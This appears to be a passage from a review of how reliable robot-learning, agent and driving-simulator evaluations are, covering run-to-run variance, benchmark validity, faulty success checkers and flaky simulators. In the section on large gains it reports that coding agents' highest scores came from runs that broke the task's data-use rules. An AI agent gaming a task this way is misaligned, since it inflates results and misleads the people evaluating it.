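Running more trials per policy reduces only the second term. In the earlier cup example, four of the five policies were perfect and one was useless. If the algorithm produces perfect and useless policies in those proportions, μ is 0.8, τ² is 0.16 and the second term is zero. With five policies and 20 trials each, the standard deviation of the overall success rate is then √(0.16/5), or about 18 percentage points. Treating the 100 trials as independent would give a standard deviation of only 4 percentage points.

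When scores are not just success or failure, each algorithm needs about 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ² training runs, again for 80% power, where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the true difference between the algorithms' average scores. In Haridevan and colleagues' hovering experiment, σ was 1.27. Showing that their algorithm beats a rival that averages 0.58 lower, at 17.5, would take about 75 runs of each if the rival's scores had the same spread.

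Reinforcement-learning researchers have known of this problem for years. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) trace it to Henderson and colleagues (2018), who showed that variation between runs made many reported improvements hard to interpret. Agarwal and colleagues (2021) found that comparisons based on a few runs per task were unreliable. They recommended reporting intervals and using summary measures that a few extreme runs cannot distort, such as the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores).

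Practice has changed slowly. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the deep reinforcement-learning papers at a leading machine-learning conference in 2022. Of the 18 that used a popular set of simulated robots, 11 reported three to five runs and only three reported more than ten.

Three runs of each algorithm are too few to show a difference at the usual 0.05 significance level with any test that makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. There are 20 ways to divide six scores into two groups of three. Even if every run of the new algorithm beats every run of the old one, a separation this complete, in either direction, would occur by chance in 2 of 20 cases, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.10. With five runs each, it can fall to 2/252, or about 0.008.

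Most methods that need fewer runs assume that the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this assumption by training two widely used algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times with different seeds on each of 59 simulated control tasks. Only about 32% of the sets of scores were compatible with a normal distribution. Many of the others were lopsided or had two peaks.

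The pendulum swing-up task shows why the shape of the score distribution matters. About 30% of the PPO runs failed, with scores near zero, but the range usually reported, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, excludes them. For example, if 70% of runs score 100 and 30% score 0, the mean is 70 and the standard deviation is 46. The range is then 24 to 116, which leaves out every failure and extends past the best score. The interquartile mean is even higher than the mean, at 90, because it discards most of the failures. Discarding them may be reasonable for ranking algorithms, but it would mislead an engineer who can train only one policy.

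A small study might miss the failures by chance. If 30% of runs fail, a study of five runs has a 17% chance of including no failures, and a study of three runs has a 34% chance. Two careful laboratories could therefore report very different results for the same algorithm.

Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentile scores as a share of the possible range. On 21 tasks that allowed a fair comparison, this averaged 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC and 12% for TD-MPC, an algorithm that plans with a learned model of its environment. In their supervised-learning experiments, where a network learns from labelled examples, it never exceeded 5%. Their scores average performance over all of training, so a run that learns late scores poorly, but the spread was similar when they measured only performance at the end.

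### How many seeds are enough

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, measured how many seeds a trustworthy comparison needs. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small, classic environments, for a total of about 37 million runs, and treated the resulting score distributions as the truth. From these distributions they drew 1,000 simulated studies for each sample size, from 10 to 1,000 seeds. For each study they computed 95% intervals by bootstrapping, or resampling the observed scores many times to see how much the average varies. Since they knew the true averages, they could count how often the intervals missed them.

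The paper gives two different thresholds for reliable intervals when all environments count equally. The main text gives more than 100 seeds per algorithm and environment, but the caption of the corresponding figure gives 50, and lists 100 for a different way of weighting the environments. Either way, the three or five seeds that many papers use are far too few for this method.

Reliable intervals can still be too wide to rank algorithms. One weighting scheme, designed so that no algorithm can win just because the weights favour it, gave valid intervals from about 10 seeds. Even with 100 seeds, those intervals were on average 0.18 wide on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. Jordan and colleagues conclude that finding the best algorithm can take hundreds or thousands of seeds. They argue that researchers should not rely on benchmark scores alone as evidence for a new idea, but should also run controlled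 experiments on how an algorithm works. In their survey of 144 papers from one conference, 91% ran benchmarks and 35% included such experiments.

These figures apply to one kind of interval and to averages over many environments, so they are not a minimum for every comparison. AdaStop, a sequential testing method by Mathieu and colleagues, adds training runs in small groups and tests after each group, up to a fixed maximum. Five runs of each algorithm were enough to show that SAC beats PPO on a simulated two-legged runner, but on a simulated one-legged hopper, the test could not distinguish them after 30 runs each. Mathieu and colleagues describe the two algorithms as performing equally on the hopper, which goes too far because 30 runs could miss a real but modest difference.

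Agents built on language models, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, have the same problem even when nobody retrains the model. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve configurations of coding agents ten times each on 500 programming tasks. A configuration's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across runs. Scores still varied when the models always chose the most probable next word. At a typical spread, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on a single task. Comparisons based on three runs of each pairing put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

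### When the gain is large

Much of this can be unnecessary when the improvement is big enough. If one policy succeeds in all five of its trials and another fails in all five, the difference is significant under Fisher's exact test (p = 0.008). Tanaka and Mahmood also compared two algorithms that learn to play video games, DQN and its successor Rainbow, with 100 runs on each of five games. Rainbow's scores vary about as much from run to run as DQN's, but its near-worst runs beat DQN's near-best ones, so a handful of runs would have been enough to rank the two correctly.

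Whether a gain is real depends on its size relative to the spread between runs, which a single run cannot show. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that one run of each agent could be enough to detect a gain of 10 points, but they already knew the spread from repeating their configurations, which gave standard deviations of at most 1.8 points. For a new task or robot, researchers must first measure the spread with repeated runs.

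A large gap can also be real but be attributed to the wrong cause. Kress-Gazit and colleagues' shirt-folding policy fell from 65% to 0% because of something in the room. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment, the seven highest scores came from runs that broke the task's rules on data use. Without those runs, the best score fell from 0.83 to 0.77. More repetitions would not have exposed either problem. Testing both policies in the same session would reveal the first, and reading the agents' code revealed the second.

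Comparing two trained policies gives only one sample of each learning algorithm, however large the gap between them. On the pendulum task, where 30% of PPO runs fail, two PPO runs have a 42% chance of producing one policy that works and one that does not.

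## What a benchmark score does and does not measure

Enough repetitions can show that one policy really scores higher than another, but not what the score measures. A benchmark is valid for a claim if its score supports that claim. Eight successes from ten fixed starting positions are evidence that the arm can move this cup to this shelf from those positions, but much weaker evidence that it can put away the dishes.

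Psychologists developed this idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) calls it construct validity and applies it to language models. One part of it, content validity, is especially relevant to robots. It means that the tasks in a test cover all the important aspects of the ability being tested.

A score can be repeatable without being valid. Suppose the cup policy has memorised ten arm movements, one for each tested starting position. It will score 100% whenever a laboratory repeats the same test, but it will fail if the cup starts anywhere else. Repeatability is still necessary, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, because a score that moves by 20 points from week to week supports very few claims.

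### LIBERO and its near-perfect scores

LIBERO is a simulated benchmark released in 2023 to test how well robots transfer knowledge as they keep learning new tasks. Researchers now use it mainly as a general benchmark for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. It has four suites of ten tasks each. The Spatial suite varies where the objects are, the Object suite varies which object the robot must move, and the Goal suite varies what the robot must do in the same scene. The Long suite has tasks with several steps. A simulated arm attempts each task from 50 fixed starting states, so a full evaluation takes 2,000 trials.

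Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *LIBERO-RIG* that the best open models succeed in 93% to 98% of these trials. Policies with scores this high can perform very differently when the scenes change. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the same network by two methods and got 97.0% and 98.2% on LIBERO. The same two policies scored 55.3% and 64.5% on LIBERO-Plus, a version with altered scenes. The ranking of policies can even reverse. ImageWAM, which uses a different network, scored lower than the first policy on LIBERO, at 92.9%, but ten points higher on LIBERO-Plus, at 65.3%.

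The scores are high partly because the test nearly repeats the training data. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that a test task typically has the same instruction, objects, background and success rule as a training task. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to see.

### Moving the objects and the camera

Zhou and colleagues tested three well-known policies that score above 90% on the original benchmark, changing the objects, their positions, the instructions, the tasks and the surroundings. The success rates of two policies, OpenVLA and π0, fell to zero once the target object had moved by more than 0.2 of the simulator's units of length. The third, π0.5, tolerated shifts of up to about 0.4. When the objects in the Goal suite changed position, π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of trials and the other two in none. The paper's headline result, a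 collapse from over 90% to 0.0%, therefore holds only for some policies and some changes.

Some of the failures suggest memorisation. When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for its usual place and closed the gripper on air. When they replaced it with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm carried out the original task anyway.

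The missing bottle is the best evidence of the three, because a policy that uses its camera to find the bottle should not try to grasp it when it isn't there. Failure on a distant object is weaker evidence, because the policy may have seen too few positions in training. The random letters are also weaker evidence, because nobody had trained the policy to refuse an instruction. In the Goal suite, where all ten tasks share one scene, good policies must at least use the words to tell ten familiar instructions apart. A policy that ignored the words would pick the right task about one time in ten, yet good policies score around 97%. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) concludes that models tend to ignore instructions completely, but that can't be true of this suite.

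*LIBERO-Plus* introduced a larger set of changes and found that success could fall from 95% to below 30% under modest changes. The benchmark has 10,030 variants of the original tasks (*OFlow*, 2026). Some change the camera view by moving the camera nearer or farther away, shifting it around the scene or turning it on the spot.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSeed*, ran all the variants with one policy, ABot-M0, which they had trained on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations. It succeeded in 96.75% of trials on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus. The Object suite fell from 100% to 83%, and the Goal suite from 98% to 75%. The drop depended heavily on what had changed:

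| What changed | Variants | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 1,142 | 94.9% |
| Background | 1,076 | 94.1% |
| Sensor noise | 1,601 | 90.2% |
| Wording of the instruction | 1,537 | 83.9% |
| Object layout | 1,525 | 79.1% |
| Camera viewpoint | 1,599 | 65.7% |
| Robot's starting pose | 1,550 | 60.8% |

The overall score of 80% therefore depends on the mix of variants. The same policy would have scored about 94% with only the lighting and background changes, and about 63% with only the camera and starting-pose changes. Nobody knows how often each change occurs in real use, so the overall score is not an estimate of how often the policy would succeed there.

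The benchmark's difficulty levels are relative too. According to *See What Matters* (2026), the benchmark's designers ran four leading models on every variant and graded each variant by how many of the models succeeded, so the hardest level consists of variants that those four models failed.

Ma and colleagues ran each variant once. With 10,030 trials, chance has little effect on the overall score, but a single trial can't show whether a policy fails on a variant every time or only sometimes. A policy that always succeeds on 80% of the variants and never on the rest gets about the same score as one that succeeds 80% of the time on every variant. An engineer could find and fix the first policy's failures much more easily. A hint about how consistent the results are comes from 101 variants that accidentally had duplicate results in the records. For three of them, about 3%, the results differed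 on whether the policy succeeded, but the duplicates were not a random sample of the variants.

Newer policies do better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% on the original setting and 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus. Its policy succeeds in 96.2% of trials with a changed starting pose, the condition where ABot-M0 did worst, but in only 60.9% with a changed camera. Policies have different weak points, and the original LIBERO score doesn't show them.

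### Changing only the robot

Cui and colleagues kept every LIBERO task the same but varied eleven properties of the hardware and its setup, including the camera's position, the calibration between camera and arm, the strength of the arm's movements, and the wear on the gripper pads. Each change had five levels of severity. For example, they rotated the camera by 2 degrees at the first level and 25 degrees at the fifth. They tested nine policies, with 500 trials for each policy under each condition, and checked that the tasks remained solvable under every condition.

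The eight policies tested on all four suites averaged 93% success on the unchanged robot, 91% at the first level of severity, 77% at the third and 51% at the fifth. X-VLA was the best policy on the unchanged robot but ranked sixth of the eight when success was averaged over all the changes.

| Policy | Unchanged robot | Average over all changes | Camera moved | Camera and arm miscalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
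| X-VLA | 97.6% | 71.0% | 29.5% | 96.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.3% | 80.8% | 77.4% | 78.1% |
| OFT-Plus | 97.0% | 79.6% | 78.7% | 66.3% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 84.6% | 74.2% | 75.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.6% | 76.1% | 59.0% | 67.3% |

X-VLA outputs the position that the hand should reach, so it can keep correcting until the hand gets there. Cui and colleagues suggest that this is why poor calibration hardly affects the policy. Policies that output relative movements may accumulate errors.

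OFT-Plus has the same design as OpenVLA-OFT but was trained further on the changes in LIBERO-Plus. It did clearly better when the scene camera moved or turned, but the two models differed by at most 2 percentage points on changes that didn't involve the scene camera. A high score on a robustness benchmark is therefore evidence of robustness to the changes in that benchmark, but perhaps to few others.

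The original LIBERO score is still valid, except as evidence for the broader claim that a policy can find and handle objects wherever they are. For a factory that bolts its camera to the frame and always puts parts in the same place, X-VLA might be the best choice in the table, and a 50-degree camera shift would be irrelevant.

### Who decides that a trial succeeded

All these scores depend on a checker, code that reads the simulator's state and reports success or failure. Benchmark designers often test the checker only on expert demonstrations. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for cases where it fails on other behaviour. A language model compared each instruction with the checker's code, predicted where the two would differ and built that situation in the simulator. A second model then judged from pictures of the scene, without seeing the code,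 whether the robot had done the task.

One study found 61 defects in 49 of the 142 tasks it examined across three benchmarks. Forty of the defects gave credit for unfinished work. In one task, the robot had to put a computer mouse on a stand, but the checker accepted the mouse while the gripper still held it 21 cm above the stand, because the software had just sent the command to open the gripper. The other 21 defects rejected valid work. One checker required two bottles to be at the centre of the table, although the instruction was only to pick them up.

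When Song and colleagues repaired the checkers and scored the same trials again, up to 9.1% of a policy's verdicts changed. The success rate may change less, because false successes and false failures partly cancel out. In RoboCasa365, one of the three benchmarks, nearly all the defects gave undeserved credit, so the errors mostly raise scores. *PROVE* (2026) found a larger problem with single actions in that benchmark, such as closing a door or turning a knob, where the built-in checkers agreed with people on only 69% of trials.

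Some trials count as successes before the robot has done anything. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) found that five of 200 test scenes registered success after about 0.3 seconds with every policy tested, so a policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5%.

Even a correct checker needs a threshold. If the cup must stand within 3 cm of a mark, 2.9 cm counts as a success and 3.1 cm as a failure. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) proposes also recording the margin, which would be +0.1 cm in the first case and −0.1 cm in the second. Readers could then see whether a policy's failures were near misses and whether a slightly different threshold would have changed the ranking.

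The effect of a faulty judge is easy to calculate. If the true success rate is s, the judge passes a share f of the failures and rejects a share g of the successes, the measured rate is

s(1 − g) + (1 − s)f.

If the judge makes these errors equally often for two policies, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by 1 − f − g. This shrinks the gap, but the better policy still scores higher as long as f + g is below 1. Often, however, the error rates depend on how a policy behaves. Suppose policy A succeeds in 70% of trials and policy B in 60%, but the judge rejects a quarter of A's successes because A put the object down in an unexpected place. If the judge makes no other errors, A scores 52.5% and ranks below B, and running more trials would only make this wrong ranking look more certain.

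Models that watch video of a trial can replace hand-written checkers, but they also make mistakes. *FailBench* (2026) tested 13 automatic judges on recordings from 14 sources. According to Song and colleagues, the best vision-language model it tested had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the average of 1 − f and 1 − g, so the factor 1 − f − g is 0.54, and a true gap of 20 percentage points would appear as about 11.

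A model's verdict can also depend on the wording of the question, even when the robot's behaviour is the same. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5.1 scored recordings of real robots for progress. Rewording the instruction with different vocabulary moved the verdict between clear failure and clear success on 15.3% of 613 recordings, and describing the task from a different perspective did so on 30.0% of 834.

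People are usually better judges, though not perfect ones. In the Toyota study, second reviewers disagreed with the original verdict in 2.3% of trials. Human judges are also slow and expensive. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 methods of judging robots and found that cheaper, faster verdicts tend to reveal less about the task.

### Copying one laboratory or using many

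Benchmark designers who work with real robots can make results easier to repeat by keeping the hardware, tasks and site the same, but the results then cover only a narrow range of conditions. Varying the setup covers more conditions but adds noise.

The Duckietown Autolab is an example of the first approach. Tani and colleagues built a model town in which small wheeled robots, each with one camera, drive along marked lanes. Fixed cameras track them, and researchers elsewhere can submit software to run there. The parts are cheap and the instructions are public, so other laboratories can build a copy.

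Tani and colleagues ran the same lane-following program nine times on one robot, and the robot's sideways position in the lane had a standard deviation of 1.3 cm. With three runs on each of three robots, the standard deviation was 3.4 cm. With six runs on one robot in Zurich and six on another in Chicago, it was 2.5 cm. The results were fairly similar across the two sites, but each site used a different robot, so the effect of the laboratory can't be separated from that of the robot. Tani and colleagues recommend testing on several robots and reporting the spread, because no two robots are quite identical. They concede that following a lane is a simple task.

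*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) took the second approach. Evaluators at seven universities used the same model of robot arm but chose their own scenes and tasks. For each of the 612 comparisons, a central server assigned two of seven policies without revealing which ones. The evaluator ran them one after the other from closely matched starting conditions, gave each a progress score from 0 to 100, and said which was better.

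To turn pairwise preferences into a ranking, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each policy a single number θ for its ability and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)).

A computer then finds the abilities that make the observed preferences most probable. If A beats B in three comparisons out of four, the best estimate of θ_A − θ_B from those comparisons is ln 3, or about 1.1. If B also beats C three times out of four, the two odds of 3 to 1 multiply to 9 to 1, so the model predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time, even if A and C were never compared.

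This prediction fails if C is good at exactly the things A is bad at. The model also assumes that every comparison took place under the same conditions, but a very easy or very hard task reveals little about which policy is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore added hidden task types, each with its own difficulty and its own adjustment for each policy. With the default of 60 types, the extended model has over 500 parameters, nearly as many as there are comparisons. A penalty keeps many of them small, but the extra detail still warrants some caution.

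To test the ranking, Atreya and colleagues asked evaluators to run the other five policies after each comparison. They then ranked all seven policies by average progress across the resulting 4,284 trials (612 comparisons × 7 policies). The pairwise rankings matched this exhaustive ranking much better than a conventional evaluation with 44 trials per policy on 17 fixed tasks did. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good match.

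However, the test favours RoboArena because the exhaustive ranking used the same tasks, scenes and evaluators as the pairwise one, and the two rankings shared two of every seven trials, while the conventional evaluation used different tasks. The result shows that a sample of comparisons can recover the ranking for RoboArena's mix of tasks, but not that this mix represents the work people want robots to do.

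Preferences also measure something different from progress scores. Evaluators regularly gave two policies the same progress score but preferred one because it moved faster or more confidently. Atreya and colleagues recommend reporting both.

### The larger test across 124 sites

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five vision-language-action policies and three general AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in 5,699 pairwise trials. The trials used several types of robot in homes, offices, factories and other places. Tasks and surroundings varied freely, but both systems in a pair had the same robot, instruction, objects and time limit.

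Their main ranking uses each system's success or failure, not the evaluator's preference. The probability that policy p succeeds at task t is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ_p − β_t)),

where β_t is the difficulty of the task. Two successes suggest an easy task and two failures a hard one, a distinction that a simple tie would lose. Only two systems tried each task, though, so the estimates of difficulty depend a good deal on the evaluator's own rating from 1 to 10.

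To test whether the ranking was repeatable, Nguyen and colleagues split the sites into two random halves many times and ranked the systems separately in each half. For two types of robot, the two rankings agreed on the order of about 85% of pairs of systems. For the third, a cheap arm called the SO-101, they agreed on 59%, when chance alone would give 50%.

They also report that random subsets of 1,123 comparisons agreed with the full ranking on 90% of pairs, and subsets of 4,755 on 95%. These figures are less informative than the split by site, because a subset of 4,755 contains 83% of the data behind the full ranking. So many comparisons are necessary partly because the systems usually fail, and when both systems in a comparison fail, the result doesn't separate them. No system succeeded in more than 13% of trials in any category of task.

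### For and against standard conditions

Standard conditions let researchers identify causes. Cui and colleagues could show that extra training helped with camera changes but not with calibration because they changed one thing at a time. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that RoboArena makes such controlled experiments difficult. Researchers who want to know whether one change to an algorithm helped will usually learn more from a fixed benchmark, provided they limit their claim to what the benchmark tests.

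A second part of RoboColosseum, in which Nguyen and colleagues did fix the tasks, provides the best evidence on the other side. They trained each of the five vision-language-action policies on the same 100 demonstrations per task and gave it 25 trials. On one type of arm, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer every time but never put a marker in a holder, while MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but succeeded with the marker in 88% of trials. A benchmark with only one of these tasks would have shown a large, repeatable and statistically convincing lead for one policy, and the choice of task would have determined which one.

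Rankings did not carry over well between robots either. Nguyen and colleagues measured agreement between the rankings on four robots with Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings, and got 0.24. Four random rankings would average 0.25, although they call the result weak agreement. Most of the disagreement comes from the humanoid, on which no policy completed any task. Among the other three robots, the average rank correlation is still low, at about 0.27. Each robot had its own set of tasks, so differences between the robots may not be the cause of the disagreement.

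The fixed tasks and the freely chosen ones also produced different rankings. On the arm with the drawer and marker tasks, π0.5 came last of the five policies on the freely chosen tasks and first on the fixed ones. Only the fixed test allowed extra training, so both rankings may be accurate but measure different abilities. The fixed test is more relevant to a laboratory that plans to train a policy for its own bench, while the freely chosen tasks are more relevant to one that wants a robot to work immediately in an unfamiliar kitchen.

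Simulated benchmarks can largely combine varied conditions with repeatable tests, though their scores may not hold on a real robot. LIBERO-Plus has thousands of different conditions, and every team can run the same ones. But once the conditions are public, teams can train on them, as the OFT-Plus team did, and a high score is then weaker evidence of robustness to other changes. Drawing new conditions for each round of testing would make it harder to train on the test, and giving every policy in a round the same conditions would keep the comparison fair.

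## Whether a simulated test gives the same answer twice

Many simulators can produce different outputs from the same inputs. Researchers often treat simulated tests as repeatable because a simulator is a program, which should produce the same output each time it starts from the same inputs. Software engineers call a test flaky if it passes on some runs and fails on others with unchanged inputs. Much of the evidence on flaky simulations comes from automated driving, where developers rely heavily on simulators because dangerous situations are hard to stage on a road.

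### How identical inputs give different outcomes

CARLA, a popular open-source driving simulator, runs on a game engine. A game engine repeatedly reads the inputs, updates the physics and draws the picture, as Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) explain in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*. To keep the picture smooth, many engines set the length of the next physics step to the time the last frame took. A car at 15 m/s moves 25 cm in a step of 1/60 of a second and 50 cm in a step of 1/30. Frames take longer on a busy computer, so the car may travel further before a braking command takes effect. Developers can remove this source of variation by fixing the step length.

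The engine also divides its work among threads, which are sequences of instructions that can run at the same time. The operating system decides when each one runs, and the order matters because computers round decimal numbers. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The same sums in the same order always give the same rounding error, but if threads or the parallel cores of a graphics processor finish in a different order, the last digit can change. That change can eventually lead the physics solver to compute a collision between two cars in one run and a near miss in another.

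Rendering is another cause of variation between runs. If the engine draws a frame between two physics updates, the image can lag behind the simulated positions, and a driving policy may brake one image later than it did in the previous run.

Sometimes the simulator is deterministic and the variation comes from the system under test. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) studies software from the elevator company Orona. The software uses a randomised search to assign elevators to passengers, so the same passengers can get different elevators each time the test runs.

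### How often the answer changes

Chance and colleagues ran each of six short T-junction scenarios 1,000 times in CARLA, with a fixed physics step and set routes for all vehicles and pedestrians. They calculated the standard deviation of each position across the runs at every instant and reported the largest value. Their limit for an acceptable deviation was 1 cm.

| Scenario | Largest deviation, all data | Largest deviation at up to 75% computer load, before any collision |
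|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two vehicles collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two vehicles and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian | 59 cm | practically zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | practically zero | practically zero |

CARLA stayed within the limit in every scenario only when Chance and colleagues kept the computer's load to about 75% and ignored everything after a collision. Running many simulations at once on one machine saves time, but it may therefore make the results less repeatable.

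Rare deviations are easy to miss. In an initial set of 1,000 runs, 997 were practically identical and three were off by about 10 cm or more. If 0.3% of runs deviate, there is a 74% chance that 100 repeats will include no deviating run.

A deviation of a few centimetres matters most when it changes a test's verdict. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran a learned driving system ten times on each of 220 short CARLA routes and found that 96 of the routes (43.6%) were flaky. Their earlier study, *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (2025), found just over 31%. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites that earlier figure as one-third.

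Osikowicz and colleagues counted a route as flaky if the number of violations of any rule differed between runs. The 43.6% therefore covers more than routes that sometimes pass and sometimes fail, since a route with one collision in some runs and two in others also counts. The differences can still be serious. On one motorway route, another car sometimes pulled ahead and cut in, causing a severe crash that ended the test. In other runs the other car stayed further back, and the tested car recovered from a milder collision and finished the route.

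The runs diverged within the first three recorded observations on 217 of the 220 routes, which suggests that most of the variation starts when CARLA sets up the scene. Developers may therefore be able to fix much of it. In MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. This shows that nearly repeatable driving simulation is possible, but it isn't a fair comparison of the two simulators, because the MetaDrive tests used different driving software and simpler traffic.

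Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested five combinations of simulator and driving software, using CARLA and another simulator called BeamNG. They scored each run with a number f, such as the smallest distance to another vehicle, and counted a failure when f was at or below a threshold. For repeated runs of one test with scores f₁ to fₙ, they defined two measures:

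- soft flakiness is max(f₁, …, fₙ) − min(f₁, …, fₙ);
- a test is hard flaky if at least one score is above the threshold and at least one is not.

Depending on the set-up, the scores varied notably in 4% to 68% of tests, and the verdict changed in 1% to 74%. The set-up that tested only lane keeping had the lowest rate of flaky tests.

Amini and colleagues also compared two versions of random testing, one that ran each test once and one that ran it several times and kept the worst score. The second found between 12 and 888 more failures. Some increase is inevitable, because a test that fails 20% of the time has an 89% chance of failing at least once in ten runs, but only a 20% chance in a single run. Luck can therefore affect the result when researchers compare two test-generation tools by the number of failures each finds in single runs.

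One response to flaky tests is to discard them. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2022) presents SDC-Scissor, a tool that tries to predict which tests are worth running. According to Amini and colleagues, the SDC-Scissor team discarded flaky tests to avoid inaccurate results. The team used simple tests, in which one car keeps its lane on a flat, sunny road, and Amini and colleagues found the least flakiness in tests of this kind. But the tests whose verdict changes are likely to be those where the car only just stays in its lane, so discarding them removes some of the most informative tests.

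Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking a simulator before the main experiment by running at least 30 scenarios ten times each. At five minutes per run, this takes about 25 hours. The check would catch flakiness on the scale they found in CARLA, but would miss a fault that affects three runs in a thousand about 41% of the time.

### Asking several simulators

Two simulators can give different results for the same scenario even if each one is perfectly repeatable, because they model vehicles and cameras differently. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran one lane-keeping system on the same 70-metre road in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG.

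The MultiSim method searches for roads on which the car fails in more than one simulator. It runs each candidate road in every simulator in an ensemble and gets a separate score from each. It then creates new roads by combining and altering those on which the car drove badly and the simulators' scores were similar. On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid, meaning they also occurred in other simulators, compared with 47% for single-simulator searches.

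Comparing simulators helps engineers decide which failures to investigate first, but agreement between them does not show that a failure would happen on a road. Simulators may share a simplification, and a real fault may appear only in the one that models the relevant effect. A single run in each simulator is also not enough to tell a difference between simulators from ordinary flakiness. If a scenario fails half the time in both, the results of single runs will differ half the time.

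Running every test in both a fast, simple simulator and a slow, detailed one takes a long time, so *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to predict when the two will give the same verdict. The method uses the fast simulator when the classifier predicts agreement with enough confidence, and otherwise the slow one, because a failure that the fast simulator misses is worse than a false alarm, which only wastes time. Compared with testing in the detailed simulator alone, it found 2.1 times as many failures, all confirmed in that simulator, with 31% fewer detailed simulations. Here too, the detailed simulator serves as the reference, and it may be wrong.

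### Finding the cause of an intermittent failure

To find out why a test failed, engineers can use delta debugging, which shortens the input that triggered the failure. Software removes parts of the input, reruns the test and keeps any shorter version that still fails. It stops when removing any single remaining element would make the failure disappear. A day of elevator traffic with thousands of passengers might shrink to the few arrivals just before a bad assignment.

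The method relies on a single run to show whether a shortened input still fails. If a shortened input contains the cause but fails in only 30% of runs, a single run would wrongly reject it 70% of the time, leaving irrelevant events in the test. Valle and colleagues therefore run shortened inputs repeatedly, group the failures by type and test statistically whether a shortened input fails in the same way as the original. To save time, one version of their method accepts shortened inputs provisionally and repeats runs only when necessary. Another looks for stable moments in the simulation from which the shortened test can start.

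In tests on the elevator software and on a wheeled robot in the Gazebo simulator, the shortened inputs often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because the deleted events had added random variation. An engineer trying to confirm a repair may find this reliability more useful than the shorter length.

### Estimating the risk of a rare crash

Repetition alone is impractical for measuring the risk of very rare events. In one of Weng and colleagues' experiments, an automated vehicle had a crash risk of roughly 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, or one in six million, during a drive of about 400 m. Estimating that risk to within 3%, with 95% confidence, would take about 25 billion simulated drives in normal traffic.

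Importance sampling reduces the number by making dangerous situations more common in the simulation and then correcting for it. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in real traffic, q(x) its probability in the test, and ψ(x) a score that is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. After n tests, the estimated risk is

rₙ = (1/n) Σ ψ(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs in one real drive in 10,000, and the tester makes it occur in half of the simulated drives. Each simulated crash after a cut-in then counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a crash. If 1,000 simulated drives produce 5 crashes, all after cut-ins, the estimated risk per drive is 5 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in a million. The estimate is right on average as long as every crash possible in real traffic can also occur in the test. However, if the test makes some type of crash much rarer than it is in real traffic, each crash of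 that type has a very large weight, and a single one can change the estimate considerably.

The Naturalistic Adversarial Driving Environment (NADE) uses this approach for automated vehicles. Testing usually stops when the half-width of the 95% confidence interval is at most 3% of the estimated risk. Weng and colleagues ran the published NADE code in pairs on the same driving system. The two runs in a pair could differ considerably in both the estimated risk and the number of tests before stopping.

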